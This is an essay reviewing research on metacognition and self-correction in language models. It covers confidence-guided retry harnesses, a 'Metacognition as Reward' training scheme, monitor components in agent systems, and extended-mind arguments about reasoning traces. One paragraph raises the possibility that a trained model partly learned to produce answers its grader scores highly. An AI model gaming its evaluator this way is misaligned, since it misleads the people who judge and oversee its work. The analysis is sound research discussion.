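Retrying at random, with the same average number of attempts, achieved more than half of the gain. The remaining difference of 1.3 points amounts to about one question, and the 95% confidence interval for the full harness runs from 37% to 57%. This sample is therefore too small to show whether well-chosen retries produce more right answers than random ones.

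There is stronger evidence that confidence helps the scaffold decide when to stop. First attempts that the full harness accepted without retrying were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when stopping was random. Identifying answers worth keeping can save money even if it doesn't raise accuracy.

The last two rows suggest why retries needed a separate judge. The typical spread in Sonnet's confidence was only 0.05 between attempts at the same question, compared with 0.27 across questions. Its confidence was therefore a good guide to which questions were hard, but a poor guide to which of its answers to a hard question was right. By the earlier formula for retrying, a new attempt at such a question helps only if something else can choose between the answers, which here was the final comparison of the written solutions.

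This also matters for the probe results. A signal that mostly tracks question difficulty can guide how much effort a model spends, but it can't identify which line of the model's reasoning is suspect.

Only Sonnet 4.6 went through the harness, and it was the one model whose confidence had passed all the tests. A scaffold that relied on Gemma 4's reports would get less useful information. The classifier can rescale scores that are uniformly too high, but it can't tell right answers from wrong ones if their scores don't differ.

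### Better reasoning without better self-assessment

Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition in language models describes several studies which found that training models to reason better does not also make them better judges of their own answers.

Sha and others found that long reasoning improved accuracy but made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answer was right. Small models that had learned from a larger model's traces had the same problem, though in some families the smallest reasoning model judged its own answers most accurately. Liu and colleagues note that the study used only tasks that involved manipulating digits. Barkan and others asked leading models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. The predictions were better than chance, but reasoning models did no better than other models, and familiarity with the task didn't help. Hwang and others found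 no link between how well a model reasoned and how well it judged the complexity of a reading task.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, which the survey also mentions, found that R1 could not keep track of the length of its own traces. However, other researchers found that smaller models trained on R1's traces have a reliable internal estimate of how far through their reasoning they are. The models differ, but here too, measuring internal states revealed information that the model's behaviour did not.

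Some of these comparisons may be unfair to stronger models. A model that fails only on the hardest questions makes errors that are harder to notice, so its confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones less clearly even if its judgement hasn't deteriorated. Psychologists try to allow for this with the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, where d′ is the sensitivity a person or model shows in the task itself and meta-d′ is the sensitivity of its confidence to whether its answers are right. A ratio of 1 means confidence uses all the information behind the answers. The survey describes a study by Cacioli in which Llama 3 models had slightly lower ratios after instruction training than before, mainly on science questions. The study suggests that training on human preferences may weaken self-assessment in technical subjects.

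Confidence ratings also depend on how researchers ask for them. One study in the survey found that when models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, more than 75% of the ratings fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. Larger models also tend to score better on metacognitive tests, although the evidence comes mostly from very small and very large models. It would therefore be too strong to say that reasoning training generally harms self-assessment, but better reasoning clearly doesn't guarantee better self-assessment.

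An outcome reward gives little reason to expect models to estimate honestly how likely their answers are to be right, because the reward does not depend on that estimate.

### Rewarding the missing part

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition as Reward*, tried to supply this missing incentive. They had a model begin each response with a numbered list of the facts and rules it would need, followed by a short plan. If it later noticed a gap, it could state what was missing and fill it in. Another language model then graded the response:

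```
reward = (k + m)/n  +  a · (1 - 0.3 · s)  +  correct
```

The first term rewards knowledge. GPT-5.1 had listed *n* facts as necessary, of which *k* appeared at the start and *m* were recovered later. The second term rewards the model for following its own plan, where *a* ranges from 0 to 1 and *s* is 1 if the model took a shortcut to the answer. The last term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

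Training Qwen3.5-9B this way on science and medical questions raised its average score on ten benchmarks from 64.6% to 67.6%, while ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers reached 65.0%. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 60.5% before training, 61.0% with the ordinary reward and 62.2% with the new one. The larger model also gained about 8 to 9 points on three years of AIME problems, although the training questions didn't include mathematics.

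The reward trains something closer to good study habits than to self-knowledge. It doesn't require the model to report its confidence, and the main experiments don't test whether confidence matches correctness. A response that lists every fact, follows its plan and gets the wrong answer earns 2, while one that lists half the facts, takes a shortcut, follows half its plan and gets the right answer earns 0.5 + 0.35 + 1 = 1.85. Rewarding a model for keeping to its plan could even discourage it from changing a plan that turns out to be bad, and making such changes is a large part of control in Nelson and Narens's framework.

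Help from other models may also account for some of the improvement. The grader was a model with 397 billion parameters, and GPT-5.1 had written the lists of necessary facts. When the 9-billion-parameter model graded instead, the gain on science questions fell from 3.8 to 2.1 points, and on medical questions from 1.7 to 0.6. On three sets of questions about long documents, the trained model scored 17.2 points higher for knowledge and 10.7 for following its plan. But the grader had also supplied the rewards, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce answers that this grader scores highly.

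The survey by Liu and colleagues describes other methods that come closer to rewarding self-assessment. Kim and others trained reasoning models to predict their own success rate and the length of their solutions, which also improved accuracy. Yeom and others used a model's own signals about whether its answer was right, which improved both accuracy and calibration. Zhao and others trained models to estimate the likely value of further reasoning on a problem before they start. DeepSeekMath-V2 is similarly rewarded for assessing its own proofs honestly. If such methods work reliably, they could make some of the harness unnecessary, because the model would have practised the decision that the classifier now makes.

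### Separate checkers in agent systems

Many of the agent systems in the survey, which take many steps and use tools such as search engines, have separate parts that monitor the work instead of relying on the model to learn when to check. In one, by Sun and others, a fast monitor compares a search agent's reasoning with the evidence it has found. If the two disagree, a slower monitor consults records of earlier searches and proposes a correction. AutoCrit has separate agents for reasoning, criticism and monitoring. Another system uses a learned policy to decide when an agent should ask a human expert for help. These are research designs, so they don't show how common such monitors are in commercial products. Adding parts also usually increases the computation a system uses.

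Tsui suggests one reason a separate checker might help even if it runs on the same weights. When one agent passes its work to another, an error in the first agent's reply becomes part of the second agent's input, where models notice planted mistakes far more often. A fresh call also lacks the earlier reasoning, which seemed to do more harm than good in the harness experiment. But the low correction rate for models' natural errors limits the benefit, so a checker on the same weights probably needs another advantage, such as a search engine, tests it can run or several solutions to compare.

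## Has metacognition moved from the system into the model?

Agent systems still use separate checkers, but a reasoning model can also check its work when nothing outside it asks for a check. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, describe a general shift from "pipeline" agents, in which hand-written logic outside the model organizes the work, to "model-native" agents, which have learned to organize it themselves. Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking metacognition, so it is tempting to conclude that metacognition has moved from the system into the model. Spelled out, the argument runs:

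1. Under a scaffold, the outer program decided when to check and revise.
2. After training, the weights produce those decisions with no outer call.
3. Metacognition belongs to whatever produces the monitoring and control.
4. So metacognition has moved from the system into the model.

Sang and colleagues defend versions of the first two premises. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) come close to the third in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, where they say that an agent's metacognition is its own if the agent, not an external mechanism, exercises the control. Neither paper combines the premises or draws the conclusion. Sang and colleagues are fairly cautious about reflection. They discuss DeepSeek's R1 under planning, and they class SCoRe as a pipeline method because a fixed procedure still structures the revision. Three of the four model-native reflection systems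 in their overview learned reflection by supervised fine-tuning alone.

### What the weights leave out

Sang and colleagues define the two kinds of agent roughly as follows:

```
pipeline:      action = f(model's policy)
model-native:  agent's policy = model's policy
```

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, and f stands for the outer program or prompt. Taken literally, the second line fits no language model in use. The weights turn a text into probabilities for the next token, and that is all they do. A program has to pick a token, add it to the text and run the network again:

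```
text = template(question)
repeat:
    probabilities = network(weights, text)
    token = sample(probabilities, temperature)
    text = text + token
until token is the end marker or the text reaches the limit
```

This loop would undermine the second premise if it controlled when the model checks its work. Self-Refine's program had one line that requested feedback and another that requested a revision. The sampling loop has neither, and it handles "wait" like any other token. If two models run in the same loop but check their work in different places, the difference comes from their weights. For example, reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 write "wait" after more of the planted errors.

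The loop still has some influence. If the weights give "wait" a 30% probability after a doubtful step, a random draw determines whether the trace contains the check. Lowering the temperature also made OLMo-3 write "wait" far more often, with no change in the weights. The token limit can cut off a trace in the middle of a correction, which Nelson and Narens would call control without monitoring.

R1-Zero's template is an awkward case for Sang and colleagues' definition, which counts prompts as part of the pipeline. Read strictly, the definition would make R1-Zero a pipeline agent, because the template called for thinking before answering. They can hardly intend that. But the template did require the model to think first, even though it left the checking to the model.

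A more accurate second premise would be that, given a fixed loop, template and limit, the trained weights determine how likely the model is to check its work at each point. This is a weaker claim than "with no outer call", but it is true and still describes a change since 2023.

### What the model was already doing

The first premise also has a problem, because much of the monitoring already came from the model's weights before anyone trained models to reflect. In Self-Refine, the outer program controlled when to request criticism, but the model wrote it. Sang and colleagues themselves note that such pipelines depend heavily on the base model's ability to evaluate answers.

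The scaffold sometimes supplied a verdict as well, as in Reflexion, and a reasoning model working alone has no substitute for that. "Moved" is therefore a good description only of the timing of checks, which is now set within the reasoning trace. The model already wrote the criticism when scaffolds were used, and the outside verdict is now missing unless someone provides a tool.

Liu and van der Schaar would object to the argument for a different reason. They study how agents learn, and they reserve "metacognitive" for the level that decides what to learn, how to learn it and whether the learning is working. They place Reflexion below that level because it uses feedback to do better at a particular task. Their example of a partly intrinsic learner is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It tracks its own skills and uses them to choose its next task, but it learns every skill through one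 fixed procedure that people designed.

By that standard, the training of R1-Zero moved very little metacognition into the model. DeepSeek, not the model, chose the questions, the reward, the algorithm and the length limit. Liu and van der Schaar don't discuss R1-Zero, but they judge STaR, the method of fine-tuning on successful traces, in much the same way. The argument therefore has to be about metacognition within a single answer, where a model may control when it rechecks a sum even though it has no control over how it learns arithmetic.

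### Checking oneself or checking a text

The third premise assigns metacognition to whatever produces the monitoring and control, but it leaves open what is being monitored. When a model writes "a cup costs 6,000" and then "wait", it can read its earlier sentence as text. A teacher marking homework also finds mistakes by reading a text, and we don't call that metacognition. Perhaps the model is doing the same thing with text it happened to write itself.

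The way a transformer works gives this objection some force. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes a chain of thought as hidden computation turned into public tokens, which later computation can reuse or ignore. The network can also use the activations it computed for earlier tokens, but the text and the weights fully determine them. If a researcher typed the same tokens into the same place, the network would end up in the same state, because it has no separate memory of having written them.

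The model may still have access to its own states. The probe experiments found that the activations it computes while reading the trace contain information about whether an answer is right. A model that used this information would be drawing on its own uncertainty, even if the trace were forged. The interesting question is whether the model has more information about itself than an outsider could get from the same text.

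The evidence is mixed. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Binder and others fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It made better predictions than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that it had some information about itself that the second model lacked. But when Song and others asked models about grammar, a model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

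Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who found that models could predict the strength of their own internal representations, also report a link to behaviour. They gave models a false claim and told them whether to trust the claim or their own knowledge if the two conflicted. The more evenly the two answers competed inside a model, the more closely it followed the instruction. The researchers call this supportive evidence of monitoring, which seems about right. Behaviour changed with an internal state, but the test used planted claims rather than the model's own mistakes.

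A more basic question is whether a model can distinguish its own text from other people's. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same short text in a conversation as a message from the assistant, the user or the system. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the internal representations distinguished the assistant's version from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also say that the message was theirs, and no model without this distinction could. When the researchers replaced a few coordinates of the representation in six models with those from the user's version, the models stopped saying the message was theirs.

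The mark also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a number-guessing game, a message stated that its writer had picked the secret number. Some models took the role that matched the message's apparent author, and editing the mark could change that role.

So some models do keep track of which text is theirs. However, the researchers wrote the texts, and a text counted as the model's "own" only because the template put it in the assistant's place. In Qwen3.8-27B with thinking off, removing an empty reasoning block that the template adds to assistant messages cut the probability that the model claimed the message from 0.79 to 0.10. Recognition that depends so much on formatting looks more like reading a label than remembering. Li and colleagues suggest that the mark may form during reinforcement learning in agent scaffolds, where a model has to distinguish its own actions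 from the rest of its input. They have not tested this, and their experiments used complete messages, not reasoning traces.

One could accept all this and keep the third premise by defining metacognition by what it does. Under that definition, a model that finds its own errors only by reading what it wrote could still qualify, if it finds them reliably and acts on them. In their survey, Liu and colleagues accept that language models can have metacognition in this functional sense, without consciousness or introspection, but they conclude that current models are not yet capable of robust metacognition.

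### Paper, notebooks and traces

Someone who multiplies on paper and then goes over the columns is reading a text, but we would still say they are checking their own calculation. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that if something in the world does a job we would readily call cognitive if it were done in the head, then it is part of the cognitive process. This gives us a reason to count the paper as part of the thinking.

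One of their examples comes from the video game Tetris. Rotating a falling piece on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often rotate the piece on the screen just to find out whether it fits, instead of working that out in their heads.

Their better-known example concerns Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He looks up a museum's address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks to the same place. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled the address. A twin of Otto with 51st Street written in his notebook would go there instead, even if their brains and bodies were identical.

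The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that processing can extend outside the brain from the claim that particular beliefs can, which she considers more contentious. The claim about processing is mostly enough for a reasoning trace, because the trace holds intermediate results while the work goes on. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes written scratchpads as a persistent working memory for this reason.

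There is also some evidence that writing out reasoning replaces work the network would otherwise do internally, much as pressing a button to rotate a Tetris piece replaces rotating it mentally. Van Duijn and colleagues describe research by Gurnee and others on a small set of internal activations that seems to act as a model's workspace. Disabling it impaired flexible, multi-step inference, but did much less damage when the model wrote out its reasoning.

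Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's notebook that bear on whether its contents count as his beliefs. He rarely acts without consulting it, he can easily get information from it, he trusts what he finds without question, and he consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. A trace has the first two, since every new token depends on it and the model can read it at any time.

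The condition of trusting without question is harder to reconcile with checking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises this problem for people who use language models, since Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook but a sensible user does check a model's output. The problem also applies to a model's own traces. The ordinary models in Tsui's experiments, which left most planted errors in their own replies uncorrected, meet the condition much as Otto does, while a model that checks well fails it. The condition is a poor test of self-checking because it gets harder to meet as self-checking improves. It makes more sense for stored facts than for work in progress, where rereading earlier lines is part of the work.

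Clark and Chalmers also answer the objection that Otto only perceives his notebook, while Inga has introspective access to her memory. They say that if Otto and the notebook form one system, information passing between them stays inside that system. The same reply helps answer the objection that a model only reads its trace, but it works only if the trace is part of whatever does the monitoring. Metacognition would then belong to the weights and the trace together, so it would be false to conclude that it moved into the weights.

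Critics of the extended mind point out that anyone already certain that a notebook is not part of a mind could conclude the same about a device in the skull that worked like a notebook. Clark and Chalmers's argument therefore can't establish that a reasoning trace is part of a model's mind, if a model has one. It does show that the trace can't be excluded just because it is text.

### Weights, trace or system

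Clark and Chalmers's argument applies to scaffolds as well as to the trace. A scaffold that reliably supplies criticism does a job that we would call cognitive if it happened inside the model. Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real cognitive resources are portable, available wherever the thinker goes, and reply that only reliable coupling matters. By that standard, a controller that runs on every request to a commercial product is a better candidate for part of the cognitive system than one that a researcher switches on for an afternoon.

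Two papers on agent memory apply similar limits. *The Library Theorem* (2026) regards a transformer with an indexed file store as a different cognitive system from the transformer alone, but only if the model consults the store. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) argues that easy access to a memory is necessary but not sufficient. It treats the conditions as met for a guard that consults the memory before the agent acts, because the scaffold's code makes the lookup automatic. The code thus guarantees the kind of lookup that Otto makes from habit.

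So any of three things could be responsible when an answer gets corrected. None of these sources separates them in quite this way, but the distinction helps in cases where people misunderstand each other.

- **The weights** carry whatever lasting disposition training produced. They are the same before, during and after a conversation.
- **The weights running with their trace** carry out the actual checking: the network reads what it wrote and continues from there. This includes the plain sampling loop, without which there is no trace.
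- **The whole system** adds any program that requests another attempt, supplies a verdict, chooses between answers or stores lessons.

van Duijn and colleagues borrow a distinction from linguistics that helps to separate the weights from the running process. Competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is how the capacity shows itself under particular conditions. Someone who can swim still can on dry land. Training may give the weights a competence for self-correction, but only a run with a trace, or a larger system, can correct anything.

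Researchers who study agents often credit the whole system. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the opposite account to that of Sang and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues write that developers first looked for capability in the weights, then in the prompt, and now increasingly in the surrounding program. A software agent can become more reliable with the same model if the program stores project notes, orders the steps, validates outputs and handles failures. Zhou and colleagues treat the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice and take no position on where the mind is. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues also describes agent design as moving cognition from the model to the system.

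The two accounts are compatible because they describe different functions. Rechecking a sum has moved into the model's reasoning trace, while running tests, keeping records and asking for approval have moved out of the model or were never in it. A coding agent today may rethink an edit in its trace and, within a minute, learn from an external test that the edit was wrong.

### Four configurations

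The table applies the three candidates to four common arrangements.

| Configuration | What starts a check | What deserves the credit for a correction |
|---|---|---|
| A reasoning model alone | A token such as "wait" that the model generates | The weights running with their trace |
| The same weights with thinking off | Usually nothing, unless someone adds a cue | The weights and whatever supplied the cue |
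| A model fine-tuned on another model's traces | A token generated in the style of those traces | The weights running with their trace, if the checks follow the model's own errors |
| A reasoning model inside an outer controller | The model within an attempt, the controller between attempts | The running model for repairs within an attempt, the whole system for repairs by retrying |

A reasoning model alone is the best case for the original argument that metacognition has moved into the model. It checks its work without an outside request because training gave it the tendency to do so. That tendency is in the weights, but the checking itself happens in the reasoning trace during a run, and stopping the model at its first answer lowers accuracy somewhat.

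Self-correction depends on more than a model's weights. In Tsui's tests, Qwen3-32B corrected most planted errors in its own reply with thinking on, but almost none with it off unless he added "Wait", even though the weights were the same throughout. Tsui was not doing the monitoring himself, because he added "Wait" every time rather than only when he noticed an error.

**Fine-tuning on another model's traces** teaches a student model when to doubt itself, but the traces come from a model that made different mistakes, so the student's checks may not really be its own. Liu and van der Schaar face a similar question, because people design every agent, and they answer that it depends on who makes the decisions now. By that rule, a distilled model's checks are its own once it runs without the teacher.

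However, a student model that imitates its teacher's self-corrections might write "wait" where the teacher would have made a mistake, and miss its own mistakes. In the multiplication experiment, the model that had imitated traces with corrections almost stopped retrying wrong answers when the problems got longer. The important test is therefore whether, on new problems, a model expresses doubt where it has made an error. A model trained only on finished revisions, as in Constitutional AI, may answer well without checking its work at all.

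When a reasoning model runs inside a controller, there is one loop within another. In the harness built around Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model reported its confidence and a small classifier determined whether to try again. The model could also reconsider a step within each attempt, which the classifier would not detect. It is fair to say that the model corrected itself if it repaired an error within one attempt, but misleading if the answer changed because the classifier rejected the first attempt.

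### Observations that would favour each candidate

Self-correction would be mostly a property of the weights if the model caught its errors at about the same rate when everything around the weights changed, including the template, the temperature, and whether thinking was on. Stronger evidence would be corrections that happen before the model writes anything, driven by an internal signal that researchers could switch off. The model that revised its answer in its internal states, without revision markers, comes closest so far. In Tsui's tests, one added word had a large effect on self-correction in ordinary models, which is evidence against crediting their weights.

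The trace would deserve a share of the credit if its content affected the answer. *Understanding LLM Failures* proposes testing this by comparing a model's direct answer to a problem with its answers after four kinds of text: its own trace, a correct trace inserted by researchers, a slightly corrupted trace, and an irrelevant passage of the same length. If the irrelevant passage helped as much as the model's own trace, the benefit would come from extra computation, not from the trace's content. If the corrupted trace misled the model in predictable ways, the content would be influencing the answer.

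Two further comparisons, which that paper does not propose, would separate self-monitoring from ordinary proofreading. Researchers could ask a second model of equal ability to find the errors in the trace. If it did as well as the model that wrote the trace, proofreading alone could explain the writer's success, without any special access to itself. Researchers could also give the writer equally faulty traces from other models, in the same place in the conversation. If it detected errors better in its own traces, that would suggest something more than proofreading. The errors would have to occur naturally, because planted ones may look foreign to the model.

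The gain should be credited to the whole system if it persists when the model changes but the controller stays the same. To test this, researchers could run several models of similar ability in one harness, then run each without it at the same cost. They could also replace the controller's decisions with random ones, as in the harness experiment, but on far more than 100 questions. If the gain appeared only with a model whose confidence reports were accurate, it should be credited to both the model and the controller.

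### Naming the configuration

Qwen3-32B can correct itself with thinking on. With thinking off it can barely do so, but adding one word restores most of the ability. Unless these conditions are stated, the claim that the model can correct itself doesn't tell a reader what to expect, and two researchers could test it properly and get contradictory results.

A usable claim would specify the weights, the mode and template, the sampling settings and the token limit. It would also specify whether a prompt requested the revision, whether the model received a test result or other verdict, and whether the errors were planted or the model's own. An example is "With thinking on and no prompt to revise, Qwen3-32B recovered from about 89% of the errors that researchers planted in its reply." From that wording, a company could see that the model might not keep catching its mistakes if the company turned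 thinking off to save money.
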